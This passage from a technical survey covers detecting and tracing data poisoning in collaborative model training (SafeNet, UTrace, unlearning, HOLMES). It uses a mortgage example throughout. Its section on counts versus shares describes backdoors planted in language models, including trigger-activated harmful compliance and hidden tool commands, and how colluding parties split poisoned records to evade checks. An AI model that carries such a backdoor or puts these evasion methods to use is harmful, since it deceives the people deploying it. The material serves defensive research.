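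These results are probably due mostly to the vote. The malicious owners trained on clean records as well as poisoned ones, because a model trained only on poisoned records would have been easy to filter out. In an example with ten kinds of clothing, Chaudhari and colleagues set the filter's threshold at only 30% accuracy to avoid excluding honest models. A contaminating bank's model would easily pass such a lenient filter, but it would have only one vote.

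One vote can still decide a close case. When the attacker targeted images that a model had classified with low confidence, a single malicious owner succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 94% when the servers trained on pooled data. A malicious bank might tip the decision against some women with borderline applications. The vote count shows which decisions malicious banks could not have changed. If eight of ten models vote to accept an application, two malicious banks could not have altered the outcome.

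SafeNet does not reveal which owner is malicious. The result of the filter stays secret-shared, so even the servers do not learn which models they have excluded. To use SafeNet for detection, the parties would have to agree to reveal each model's accuracy, preferably for each label and attribute group.

The filter can also exclude honest owners with unusual data. Chaudhari and colleagues tested this by giving owners increasingly different mixes of clothing types. SafeNet remained fairly robust until most owners had little more than one type. At that point the local models' average accuracy on the pooled validation records was 17%, and SafeNet's protection against attackers failed. Chaudhari and colleagues advise against using SafeNet when most of the models score that low.

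## Estimating a party's influence without retraining

Once the model is in use, the coordinating party may find a prediction that is clearly wrong. Suppose the joint model rejects a mortgage application from a woman with a high income and no missed payments. The coordinating party can then look for the party whose data made the model reject her, which is called poisoning traceback. This search is more precise than one based on a drop in average accuracy, because a false link that barely changes the average may have a large effect on this one decision.

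By then, however, the model may have rejected many other women. Someone also has to notice that a decision was wrong, which is hard with mortgages because a rejected applicant never gets the chance to repay. Most wrong predictions are ordinary errors that nobody caused deliberately. A bank could also report a made-up case to incriminate a competitor. *UTrace*, the main study of traceback in secure multi-party computation, assumes that the people who report errors are honest, and suggests cryptographic commitments as a protection if they are not.

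Earlier work traced errors to individual records. In *Poison Forensics* (2022), Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues repeatedly removed groups of innocent training records from suspicion until only the poisoned ones remained. In secure computation, every round would have to process the whole training set, or the servers could learn something from which records had been removed. A consortium only needs to find the responsible party, and doing so reveals less about anyone's records than tracing individual ones. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2025), Jia, Fang and colleagues proposed what they describe as the first method for finding the responsible parties in federated learning.

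### Making the model forget one party

The direct way to find the cause of a wrong prediction is to retrain the model without each party's data in turn and see whether the error disappears. Camel, a system that Lycklama, Küchler and colleagues published in 2022, replaces retraining with approximate unlearning. For each party, Camel starts from the finished joint model and trains it a little further to remove the influence of that party's records. If the error then disappears, that party is the suspect.

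In the version that *UTrace* analyses, forgetting a party means training the model to treat every label as equally likely on that party's records, while it keeps learning the usual labels on everyone else's. The party's score is the resulting rise in loss on the observed error, calculated as if the wrong answer were correct. A large rise means the model has become much less confident in that answer.

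The effect is easiest to calculate for a backdoor whose trigger appears in no honest record. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, $C$ the number of labels and $s$ the forgotten party's share of all the altered records. After forgetting, the probability is

$$q' = q - s\left(q - \frac{1}{C}\right)$$

With ten labels, $q = 0.999$ and a single attacker, $s$ is 1, so forgetting the attacker lowers the probability to 0.1 and raises the loss from 0.001 to 2.3. If four attackers share the altered records equally, forgetting one lowers the probability only to 0.77, but the loss still rises to 0.26. In both cases, forgetting an honest party leaves the probability and the loss unchanged.

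Exact retraining can do worse than approximate unlearning when there are several attackers, because they mask each other. After one attacker's records are removed, a model flexible enough to fit every record perfectly still learns the full backdoor from the other attackers' records. Approximate unlearning keeps the forgotten party's altered records in the training data but gives them uninformative labels, which contradict the other attackers' records.

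The signal is weaker for a contaminated attribute, because honest records contain it too. For example, the malicious bank records 300 rejected men as women. The table shows the chance of rejection that a model using only the applicant's sex would predict for a woman.

| Party removed | Chance of rejection after exact retraining | Chance of rejection after approximate unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 30.4% |
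| Malicious bank | 20.0% | 26.5% |
| An honest bank | 31.4% | 33.0% |

Unlearning still distinguishes the malicious bank from the honest ones, but it removes less than half of the attack's effect, so the woman's application might well still be rejected. The coordinating party should therefore compare the change in loss across parties instead of waiting for the decision to change.

### Comparing gradients

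UTrace uses the model's training history to estimate which records pushed it towards the wrong answer, without removing any record's influence from the model.

During training, the gradient of the loss on a record shows how to change the model's parameters to fit that record better or worse. The coordinating party can calculate the same gradient for the observed error, again treating the wrong answer as the correct label. If the two gradients point the same way, training on the record also made the wrong answer more likely. Cosine similarity measures this agreement. It is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

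The direction changes as the model learns, so UTrace saves the model at a set $\mathcal{T}$ of points during training, called checkpoints, and adds up the similarities. For a training record $z$ and an observed error $\hat{z}$, the score is

$$I(z, \hat{z}) = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \eta_t \, \frac{\langle g_t(z),\, g_t(\hat{z}) \rangle}{\lVert g_t(z) \rVert \, \lVert g_t(\hat{z}) \rVert}$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient at checkpoint $t$ and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, the size of the training steps at that point. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients matters because a record that the model already fits well has a very short gradient. Without the division, an altered record would count for little as soon as the model had learned it.

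This score, which UTrace takes from earlier work by Hammoudeh and Lowd, belongs to a single record. To get a score for party $i$, UTrace sorts its records from the highest score to the lowest and averages the first $k$:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} I_{(j)}$$

The average over all of a party's records would hide a small attack. Suppose a party has altered five of its 5,000 records (0.1%). Honest records have scores around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the altered ones score 0.6. They raise the party's overall average by 0.0006, less than half a standard error. With $k = 32$, an honest party's score would be about 0.28 and the malicious party's about 0.34, a difference of roughly seven standard errors.

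This only works if honest records rarely score as high as altered ones. That is plausible for a trigger, which honest records don't contain, but a contaminated attribute can be common. In a simple model that adds up weighted attributes, any rejected woman's record pushes the model towards rejecting women, whether or not the bank altered it. An honest bank in the mortgage example has 40 rejected women, enough to fill its top 32 places. The malicious bank has 340, but its 32 highest scores would be only slightly higher. To tell the two banks apart, the coordinating party would have to set $k$ well above 40. For a rare attribute, such as a country with four applicants per bank, a small $k$ would work much better.

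Scoring gradients individually prevents multiple attackers from masking each other, because a record's score at a given checkpoint does not depend on how many copies of it other parties supplied.

### Tests on four attacks

The main experiments in *UTrace* divided the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 almost evenly among ten owners, of whom one to four were malicious. The researchers tested four existing attacks:

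- BadNets adds a trigger to images and changes their labels.
- Subpopulation mislabels images that resemble a small target group, without a trigger.
- Witches' Brew makes slight changes to correctly labelled images so that the model misclassifies one chosen image.
- Sleeper Agent makes similar changes to teach the model a backdoor.

They compared UTrace with approximate unlearning. To set each method's threshold, they trained models on clean data, scored the owners for these models' ordinary errors, and chose a level that only 0.1% of the scores would exceed. The table gives the share of malicious owners who scored above the threshold.

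| Attack | Joint rate | UTrace, one malicious owner | UTrace, four | Unlearning, one malicious owner | Unlearning, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5% | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Subpopulation | 2% | 72% | 24% | 92% | 2% |
| Witches' Brew | 1% | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent | 1% | 35% | 0.2% | 79% | 9% |

UTrace found nearly all the owners behind BadNets attacks, and at most 0.02% of honest owners scored above its threshold. Unlearning found all the attackers, but when there was only one, it also flagged 2.5% of honest owners, far more than the intended 0.1%. With nine honest owners, that could lead to a false accusation in about one in five investigations. The loss on a well-learned backdoor is so close to zero that unlearning an honest owner's data can change it by a large factor.

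On the other attacks, neither method found many owners once four of them shared the altered records. Subpopulation is the closest of the four attacks to a contamination attack, because it affects a naturally occurring group and needs no trigger. UTrace's detection rate for it fell from 72% to 24%. This result is a better guide to the mortgage case than the one for BadNets, but none of the experiments tested a contaminated attribute.

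They also did not test the very low rates that motivate the top-$k$ step. Even at a joint rate of 1%, one malicious owner has altered about 10% of its data, and four have each altered about 2.5%.

The rankings were much better than the detection rates suggest. For Witches' Brew, the owner with the highest UTrace score was malicious in every test, even in those with four attackers, where no attacker exceeded the threshold. If the coordinating party has good evidence that an error comes from poisoning, it can start by investigating the highest-ranked owner. Without such evidence the ranking is less useful, because some owner will rank first for an ordinary error too.

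Having more owners affected the two methods differently. With eight malicious owners out of 20, UTrace found 43% of them for BadNets, while unlearning found all of them. For Subpopulation, UTrace found 60% and unlearning found none. On text and malware data, UTrace sometimes found far more of the malicious owners than unlearning did. In a backdoor attack based on writing style, it found 81%, while unlearning found under 5%. An attacker who expects the coordinating party to use unlearning scores can also design an attack that usually evades them. The researchers demonstrated this with several attacks, which UTrace still detected.

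Each method catches attacks that the other misses, so the coordinating party has a reason to use both. A September 2025 revision of the paper combines them, but the figures here are for the original version, which keeps them separate.

### Choosing k and the threshold

The best value of $k$ depends on the attack, which the coordinating party does not know in advance. On CIFAR-10, values below 16 weakened detection because the altered records might not be among the few that counted. A value of 32 worked well for several attacks. When four owners carried out the BadNets attack, raising $k$ from 32 to 64 reduced the share found from nearly all to under 40%. For the Subpopulation attack with four owners, 256 was best.

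*UTrace* attributes the damage from a large $k$ to dilution by honest records. This cannot fully explain the damage for BadNets, because each of the four owners held about 625 altered images, many more than 64. Perhaps some altered images had only moderately high scores, or honest images from the target class scored almost as high. In either case, a good $k$ depends on more than the number of altered records.

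Setting the threshold requires clean models for comparison, and the coordinating party may not have any. It could use a model trained on a small trusted dataset, but ordinary errors in that model might have a different range of scores from those in the joint model. False alarms also add up if the coordinating party investigates every error. A model that is 84% accurate makes 1,600 errors in 10,000 applications. With ten parties and a false alarm rate of 0.1% per party for each error, investigating all 1,600 would produce about 16 false accusations.

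Using several errors together could help. If the joint model has wrongly rejected 50 women, the coordinating party can average each bank's score over all 50, which reduces the effect of anything peculiar to one applicant. *UTrace* traces one error at a time but suggests that tracing harder attacks may require more than one.

The nearly uniform division of the data favours the method, as it did Hayes and Ohrimenko's chi-square test. A bank whose genuine decisions are harsher on women could also get a high score without altering its data.

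### The cost in secure computation

For ordinary pooled data, the extra work is modest because a program inside the trusted execution environment can store the gradients as it trains the model. In secure multi-party computation, where every operation is slow, the overhead depends on how much the servers can compute beforehand.

Camel prepares one adjusted model per party. In the CIFAR-10 settings that *UTrace* reports, training takes 30 passes through the data, and unlearning takes five more passes per party, or 50 for ten parties. Retraining once without each party would take the equivalent of 270 passes. Camel's preparation took 696 hours on a fast local network with a semi-honest protocol, which assumes the servers follow the rules but may try to learn from what they see. At the same speed per pass, the retraining would take about five months.

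UTrace's preparation took 374 hours. UTrace calculates gradients only for the network's last layer, which avoids most of the computation, and compresses each gradient to 64 numbers with a random projection. This projection roughly preserves the inner products in the formula. With 50 checkpoints, the servers store 160 million numbers in total, whereas a full gradient would have about 11 million numbers for every image at every checkpoint. The parties do not have to supply their data again, so a contaminating party cannot block an investigation by withdrawing, and an honest party can delete its records after training.

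Camel is faster once an error comes in because it runs each adjusted model only once. With a stricter protocol that also protects against servers that don't follow it, Camel took 27 seconds on the local network. UTrace took 187 to 217 seconds because it calculates the error's gradient at every checkpoint.

Fixed checkpoints have a disadvantage too. The researchers spaced them evenly through training, so if the model learns the false link very early or very late, most of the checkpoints may fall outside that period.

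### Removing a party with an influence function

Another way to approximate retraining is to calculate where the parameters would move if one party's data disappeared. Let $w$ be the party's share of the joint training set, $\nabla \ell(\theta; D_i)$ the gradient of the loss on its data at the trained parameters $\theta$, and $H$ the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. For a small removal,

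$$\Delta\theta \approx w\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(\theta; D_i)$$

The Hessian has one row and one column for each parameter, so even a model with 188,810 parameters has a Hessian with more than 35 billion entries. *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) avoids building it. The method starts with an estimate of the answer and improves it in ten steps, each of which takes about as much computation as calculating a gradient. On CIFAR-10 with ten parties, removing one party was almost 48 times faster than retraining.

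One test of the method used a backdoor that one of ten parties had inserted by altering half of its data. Before removal, the backdoor worked on 84% of images with the trigger. The method reduced this to 71% in 4.3 seconds, while retraining without the party reduced it to under 10% but took 31 minutes. Accuracy on clean images stayed within 0.1 points of 72.6% throughout, so it did not indicate how much of the backdoor was left.

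The sign of the update may partly explain the weak result. Mahdavi and colleagues print the formula and the algorithm with a minus sign, which gives the change from increasing a party's weight, not from removing the party. If their code also uses the minus sign, it moves the model in the wrong direction. The method also limits the size of the change, and the formula is accurate only for small removals, whereas a tenth of the data is fairly large.

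This experiment tested repair, not detection, because the researchers specified which party to remove. To use the method for detection, the coordinating party would have to remove each party in turn and compare the effects on the observed error. A 13-point fall could be enough to identify the attacker if removing an honest party had almost no effect, but Mahdavi and colleagues do not report that comparison.

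*Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026) still retrains the model in federated learning, but reduces the work by using only some of the remaining parties for a small number of rounds. The method keeps a short history of each party's updates during training, then selects parties that are informative about the overall task but have little in common with the party to be removed. This might also exclude an accomplice with similar updates, which would reduce masking. But the method is designed for deletion requests, in which the party to remove is already known.

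### A separate module for each party

If the coordinating party can choose the model's design, it can choose one that lets it leave a party out with almost no computation. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models. Each data owner receives a copy of a public model and trains an additional module on its own data, while the public part stays fixed. The final model contains all the modules and a router that chooses which modules process each piece of text. Because no other module has learned from the owner's data, switching off the owner's module removes the data's influence without further training.

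To trace an error, the coordinating party could run the same input with each module switched off in turn. It could also run the public model with one party's module at a time, so that a second attacker could not mask the first. With ten parties there are 1,024 combinations of modules, few enough to calculate exact Shapley values for a single prediction without retraining.

The false link should be stronger in a module trained on one party's data, as in a local model. But the contaminating party also gains more control because it trains the module itself. It can change the parameters directly as well as its records, and it may be able to make the router choose its module more often. An optional last step in *FlexOlmo* tunes the router on public texts that resemble each owner's data. After this step, switching off a module no longer removes all of its owner's influence, because the owner's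 choice of texts has affected the whole router.

Shi and colleagues designed the system for owners who want to withdraw their data or restrict its use. They evaluated models with up to 37 billion parameters on 31 tasks, including question answering, mathematics and programming. None of these tasks tests whether switching off modules can reveal a poisoned one.

A mortgage model is much smaller, and SafeNet's separate local models make something similar possible. If the parties agreed to reveal the individual votes on the woman's disputed application, the coordinating party could see which banks' models had voted to reject it.

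## How small a contamination each check can see

Hayes and Ohrimenko gave some attack sizes as joint rates and others as party rates, but both convert to a number of altered records on ADULT, where ten parties held 2,000 records each.

| Result on ADULT | Altered records | Party rate | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence test finds no difference | 20 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Independence test gives p-values far below 0.05 | over 100 | over 5% | over 0.5% |
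| Leave-one-party-out check finds nothing, if "training set" means one party's data | 20 to 160 | 1% to 8% | 0.1% to 0.8% |
| Leave-one-party-out check finds nothing, if "training set" means the joint set | 200 to 1,600 | 10% to 80% | 1% to 8% |
| Contamination accuracy reaches 22% | 1,000 | 50% | 5% |
| Precision is visibly lower on the contaminated label | 2,000 | 100% | 10% |

The independence test worked at about a tenth of the number of altered records that produced 22% contamination accuracy. Hayes and Ohrimenko demonstrated the precision check only at twice the number that produced 22%. The check may also work on smaller attacks, since a 22-point rise lowered precision by four standard errors in the risk-grade example. However, the coordinating party would need a baseline to notice the fall.

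### The range for the leave-one-party-out check

The paper uses "training set" for all parties' data combined, and "attacker training set" or "victim training set" for one party's share. By that definition, the check failed on attacks of 200 to 1,600 records.

The upper end of this range is hard to believe, given how the attack works. A party that alters 1,600 of its 2,000 records has changed 80% of its data. If half of its 2,000 people really belong to the lowest education class, the attack would alter those 1,000 records first, leaving their labels true, and then relabel 600 people from other classes. A model trained on the other nine parties' data would have classified about 70% of those 600 correctly before the attack, and would now get nearly all of them wrong. Its accuracy on this party's data would fall by about 20 points, with a standard error of one point, whereas Hayes and Ohrimenko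 called the difference they found negligible.

A range of 20 to 160 records fits much better. A party that alters 160 records may well have that many people in the lowest class. If it does, it falsifies no labels and accuracy barely changes. The order of the steps still matters in this range, because 160 false labels would lower accuracy by more than five points.

The wording therefore suggests the larger range and the mechanism the smaller one, though attacks of a few hundred records could also have gone unnoticed. If the larger range is right, the check missed an attack that made the model assign a fifth of Black people to the lowest class. If the smaller range is right, Hayes and Ohrimenko never tried the check on an attack that large, and it might have caught it easily.

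### What an undetected attack can do

Hayes and Ohrimenko show the effect of fewer than 1,000 altered records on ADULT only as a curve. If contamination accuracy rose in proportion to the number of altered records, 100 would raise it by about two points and 20 by less than half a point. These are rough guesses, because a neural network may not respond proportionally.

The mortgage example gives similar figures. A bank that alters 20 of its rejected applications raises the rejection rate among women in the joint training set from 20% to 20.7%. Altering 71 raises it to 22.5%, and the best test on sex alone detects that many four times out of five. Altering 1,000 raises it to 47%. An attacker that wants to stay hidden can therefore have only a small effect on a group of this size.

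On randomly divided data, the independence test can detect an attack well before it is large enough to do the harm reported for ADULT. The largest of these attacks raises the share of women at the malicious bank from 10% to 55%. Differences among the honest banks could hide it only if they were extreme, with shares varying by about 11 percentage points around their average of 10%. But ordinary differences between banks can easily hide an attack on one or two hundred records.

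Very small groups are the exception. The country that supplies about four applicants per bank has 40 in all, of whom eight are rejected. If one bank changes six rejected applications to list that country, the group's rejection rate rises from 20% to 30%, although the joint rate is only 0.03%. The bank then has ten applicants from the country. An honest bank that averages four would have ten or more about once in 120 cases, so the count alone is weak evidence. Counting only rejected applications gives a clearer signal, with about seven at this bank and usually none or one at the others. Even that difference might not be significant after correcting for thousands of tests. A model also might not learn a link between the country and rejection from so few records.

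As the share of poisoned data shrinks, the rise in average error that a check could detect shrinks faster than the harm. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves this for training with a smooth loss function and a well-defined minimum. A small share of poisoned data moves the model's parameters in proportion to that share, but it generally raises the average loss on clean data in proportion to the share squared. In the mortgage example, cutting the number of rejected men recorded as women from 300 to 100 reduces the rise in women's rejection rate from 10.4 points to 3.8, a factor of less than three, but it reduces the rise in average loss by a factor of almost seven.

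### Spreading the records over several parties

Colluding parties can split the altered records among themselves, which lowers each one's party rate. The table shows the mortgage example with 1,000 altered applications split among different numbers of banks. The accuracy column ignores masking by the other malicious banks, which would make each malicious bank's records look even more normal.

| Malicious banks out of ten | Altered records per bank | Party rate | False labels per bank | Accuracy of a model trained without the bank | Women's share at the bank | Gap from an honest bank, in standard errors |
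|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50% | 600 | 60% | 55% | 30 |
| 2 | 500 | 25% | 100 | 80% | 33% | 17 |
| 3 | 333 | 17% | 0 | 84% | 25% | 12 |
| 5 | 200 | 10% | 0 | 84% | 19% | 8 |
| 9 | 111 | 5.6% | 0 | 84% | 15% | 4.8 |

Three banks are enough to defeat the leave-one-party-out check. Each has 400 rejected applications, so together they can alter 1,000 of them without falsifying a decision, and accuracy on their data stays at its normal 84%. The precision check gives the same result in every row because the joint model doesn't depend on who supplied the altered records.

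The independence test still works with many more malicious banks. Even with nine, the gap usually exceeds the threshold of about 3.9 standard errors that 585 tests require. But the coordinating party would then see nine banks that agree and one that differs, and would probably suspect the honest one.

Differences among the honest banks' data lower this limit. With the two points of honest variation assumed earlier, the gap has to be about eight points for reliable detection. Five colluding banks produce a gap of nine points and six produce 7.5, so the attackers need a majority to get below eight. Smaller attacks need fewer accomplices. Hayes and Ohrimenko varied the number of malicious parties from one to nine when testing adversarial training, which still reduced contamination accuracy with seven, but they reported no such experiment for the three checks.

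### The limit for any method

A better test would not remove these limits entirely. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, studied a simpler task, in which the coordinating party only wants to estimate how common each value of an attribute is. A share $\varepsilon$ of the parties may send any records they like. Each party sends $k$ records, and each honest party's distribution differs from the common one by at most $\eta$. The smallest achievable error is then of order

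$$\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{k}}$$

where the error is the sum of the differences between the estimated and true probabilities of all values. No method can reliably get below $2\eta + \varepsilon/\sqrt{2k}$, even with an unlimited number of parties.

The term $\varepsilon/\sqrt{k}$ arises because an honest party's share of women differs from the true share by chance, by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{k}$. A malicious party can shift its own share by that much and still look honest. Only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the parties do this, so the overall estimate shifts by order $\varepsilon/\sqrt{k}$. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) points out that malicious parties can move the estimate much further only if many of them differ from the true share by much more than chance would explain. Chance variation is also why the detectable party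 rate in the chi-square test falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The term $\eta$ is honest heterogeneity, the most that any honest bank's data differs from the common distribution. If all the honest banks' customers differ from the wider population in the same direction, that shared difference cannot be detected from the data. Adding records or parties does not reduce $\eta$. For ten banks with one attacker and 2,000 records each, $\varepsilon/\sqrt{k}$ is about 0.2 percentage points. If honest banks differ from the common distribution by up to two points, $\eta$ is about ten times as large as $\varepsilon/\sqrt{k}$. With 200,000 records per bank, $\varepsilon/\sqrt{k}$ falls to about 0.02 points, and $\eta$ is about a hundred times as large.

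The limit would be far worse if the coordinating party did not know who sent each record. Jain and Orlitsky show that if any tenth of the records may be false, an error of 0.1 is unavoidable. Knowing the sources reduces the part of the error due to chance to about 0.002. With three parties, one of them malicious, averaging the two whose data agree most closely is enough.

These papers also give methods that approach the limit, but their guarantees do not cover a group of ten banks. Qiao and Valiant's main method requires fewer than one party in 900 to be malicious. Jain and Orlitsky's method tolerates up to 40% malicious parties in theory, and in simulations with up to 49% it did nearly as well as a method given a list of the malicious parties. It removes parties whose share is too far from the median across parties. For ten banks with one attacker, the formula for the allowed distance gives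 about 15 percentage points, so a bank could alter about 17% of its records without being removed. The guarantee also requires many more than ten parties. The lower bound on the error, however, applies to groups of any size.

Konstantinov and colleagues extended the analysis from estimating shares to training a model. If fewer than half the parties are malicious and $h$ parties are honest, the model's error can come within a distance of order

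$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{hk}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{k}}$$

of the best possible, leaving out logarithmic factors. The first term is the usual error from learning on a limited amount of honest data, and the second is the cost of the attackers. With nine honest banks and one attacker, the two add up to about 0.010, compared with 0.022 for a bank that trains alone. Constant factors change both figures, but an honest bank can gain from joining even if one member cheats.

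This gain depends on using the information about which party supplied each record. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that a method that merges all the records can fail no matter how much data it has. When one party in ten is an attacker, there are cases in which the method's error exceeds 1.4% with probability at least 1 in 20, even though a perfect classifier exists. In Hayes and Ohrimenko's setting, the server trains the joint model on merged records in this way. Adding more parties cannot remove the attackers' effect if the share of malicious parties and the number of records per party stay the same.

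The analysis assumes that all honest parties draw their data from the same distribution, so it has no equivalent of $\eta$. Konstantinov and Lampert include one in their bound for learning with a trusted reference set, where the possible error grows with each party's discrepancy from the target population. Both results concern average error, so a model can satisfy them while performing very badly on a small group.

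### The share or the number of altered records

Larger datasets help the coordinating party only if the harm follows the share of altered records and not their number.

There is good evidence that backdoors in language models depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. They added documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers also fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and increasing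 the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

Later tests disagree about whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data. *SilentCall* (2026), which studies hidden commands in models that operate software tools, supports the earlier finding that the number matters. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data, and backdoors became common from about 1,000. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold across its 161 training runs. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that the share determined the result for an attack targeting Catholicism, measured by how often the model mentioned it. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with twice as many of each. Halder and colleagues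 studied poisoning without a trigger and found that the loss of general quality in their language models followed a power law in the poisoned share.

Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small image classifier on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label 7, along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 had the patch, the classifier mistook only 9.8% of them for a 7. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%. They suggest that the classifier learned from the clean pictures that the digits themselves did not explain the label 7, so it associated the label with the patch. In joint training, honest parties' data could have the same effect. A model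 trained only on the contaminating party's records might therefore look harmless, which would weaken the check that tests each party's local model on everyone else's data.

These results are only indirect evidence about false links in tabular data, because honest records contradict such a link. No honest document contains the trigger phrase, so adding more of them gives the model no reason to unlearn it. Honest mortgage applications do come from women, and most of those are accepted. If $g$ women apply, a share $\rho$ of them are rejected, and the attacker records $a$ rejected men as women, the rejection rate among women becomes

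$$\frac{\rho g + a}{g + a}$$

The effect depends on $a/g$, the ratio of altered records to honest ones with the same attribute. The 300 altered records that raised the rate from 20% to 30% among 2,000 women would raise it only to 21% among 20,000. For a common attribute, the attacker therefore has to alter more records to have the same effect as the joint training set grows, so larger datasets favour the coordinating party.

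The poisoned documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words), whereas an altered application may differ from an honest one in a single field. Producing gibberish is also a drastic change in behaviour, while a contamination attack only needs to shift some decisions. Souly and colleagues say they tested a narrow subset of backdoors, and they did not test whether these would survive the further training that language models normally receive.

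A rare attribute works more like a trigger because few honest records contradict the poisoned ones. If no honest record has the attribute, $g$ is zero and the size of the dataset may matter little. But 250 applications with an occupation code that no other bank uses would stand out in even a simple table of counts. An attacker could avoid this by choosing a rare combination of common values, which the coordinating party would find only by testing combinations.

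## Cost, access to data and what to do after a flag

The coordinating party can run more than one check, because on pooled records most of them need little computation compared with training the joint model. The table gives the computation each check needs for $n$ parties and $d$ attributes, with $d = 13$ as in the earlier examples.

| Check | Work | 10 parties | 20 parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision on each label | One pass over the validation records | 1 | 1 |
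| Attribute tests on every pair of parties | $d\,n(n-1)/2$ tables | 585 | 2,470 |
| Attribute tests of each party against the rest | $d\,n$ tables | 130 | 260 |
| Discrepancy between every pair | $n(n-1)/2$ classifiers | 45 | 190 |
| Leave-one-party-out check | $n$ further trainings | 10 | 20 |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^n - 1$ trainings | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |

Running many pairwise tests adds little computation, because one pass over the records gives each party's counts for every attribute, and each table combines two sets of counts. The main drawback of more tests is a stricter threshold. With 2,470 tests, a p-value has to be below 0.00002 to raise an alarm.

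The leave-one-party-out check trains one model per party, using all the records except that party's. With ten parties, this takes about nine times as much work as training the joint model, and with twenty it takes about 19 times as much. If every new party also brings another 2,000 records, doubling the number of parties roughly quadruples the work. Hayes and Ohrimenko warned that the check may take too much computation for large datasets or many parties. The extra work hardly matters for 20,000 rows of personal details, since a small network learns them in minutes. Testing each party's local model on everyone else's records takes even less work. Ten local models, each trained on a tenth of the data, together take about as much work as one joint model, and the server already trains them under the release rule.

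Secure computation makes training much slower. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) reports training times for three servers that compute on secret shares. Training a simple model on ADULT took two minutes on a fast local network with servers that follow the protocol. It took an estimated 2.1 days over a simulated long-distance network with protection against servers that don't follow it. At those speeds, retraining the model without each of ten parties in turn would take between 18 minutes and 19 days. For the paper's CIFAR-10 image classifier, it would take between six days and more than eight years.

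### What each check needs and what it names

In the table below, "similar parties" means that the check works only if honest parties' data are enough alike for contamination to stand out.

| Check | Each party's records | Labels | Separate validation data | Similar parties | An observed error | What it names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision on each label | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Label, and attribute if computed by group |
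| Independence test of an attribute | Counts only | No | No | Yes | No | Party and attribute |
| Test of an attribute with the label | Counts only | Yes | No | Only in how the two are linked | No | Party, attribute and label |
| Discrepancy between datasets | Yes | Yes | Optional | Yes | No | Party |
| Leave-one-party-out check | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Party |
| Local models on other parties' records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Party, and label if computed by label |
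| Influence or unlearning scores | Yes | Yes | No | To set the threshold | Yes | Party |

Inside a trusted execution environment, the agreed code can run all of these checks on raw records. The parties should include them from the start, because adding a check later means everyone has to review new code and perhaps resend the data.

In plain federated learning, the server can test each participant's update but cannot verify any counts the participant reports. A malicious bank can train on altered records and report the counts from its unaltered ones. Secure aggregation also hides the individual updates, which leaves only checks on the combined model or the combined data, such as precision and voting. The server cannot ask for the sum without one bank, because subtracting it from the full sum would reveal that bank's update.

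Secure multi-party computation can run any check, and cheaper protocols exist for the tests that need no training.

### HOLMES: testing distributions without seeing the data

Most of the work in a distribution test involves one party's data at a time. For example, each bank can count its own female applicants, and only the final comparison involves two banks. *HOLMES* (Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses secure computation only for that comparison. Before it, each party calculates its own statistics and gives every other party a zero-knowledge proof that the calculation is correct, without revealing the records.

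Each party loads its data into both the proof system and the secure computation before the parties announce which tests they want. An attacker that knew the tests in advance could adjust its data to pass them, like the careful attacker that kept its totals for women and rejections unchanged. A party that pretends to lose its connection and asks for a second attempt must reuse the same data.

A dishonest party might load clean records for the proofs and altered ones for training. To prevent this, the parties draw a random number $\beta$ after loading and compute

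$$\rho = r + \sum_{k=1}^{N} x_k\,\beta^k$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the party's loaded values and $r$ is a random number that hides them. The party must then prove that the data in the proof system give the same $\rho$. Two different datasets are very unlikely to agree at a random $\beta$. For 41,188 values and the number system that Chang and colleagues used, the probability is below one in a hundred trillion. In their experiment, the check took less than a hundredth of a second.

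Tests on several attributes at once need a further trick. In a bank's marketing records, age, job, marital status and education form 37,500 combinations. To hide which combination a record belongs to, a straightforward protocol has to update all 37,500 counts for every record, which takes about 100,000 seconds, or 28 hours. HOLMES instead gives each combination 200 pseudorandom signs, each +1 or −1, and every record adds its 200 signs to 200 running totals $s_v$. If $O_j$ is the number of records with combination $j$, $p_j$ its expected share and $q_v$ the expected totals, then

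$$\sum_j (O_j - Np_j)^2 \approx \frac{1}{200}\sum_{v=1}^{200}(s_v - q_v)^2$$

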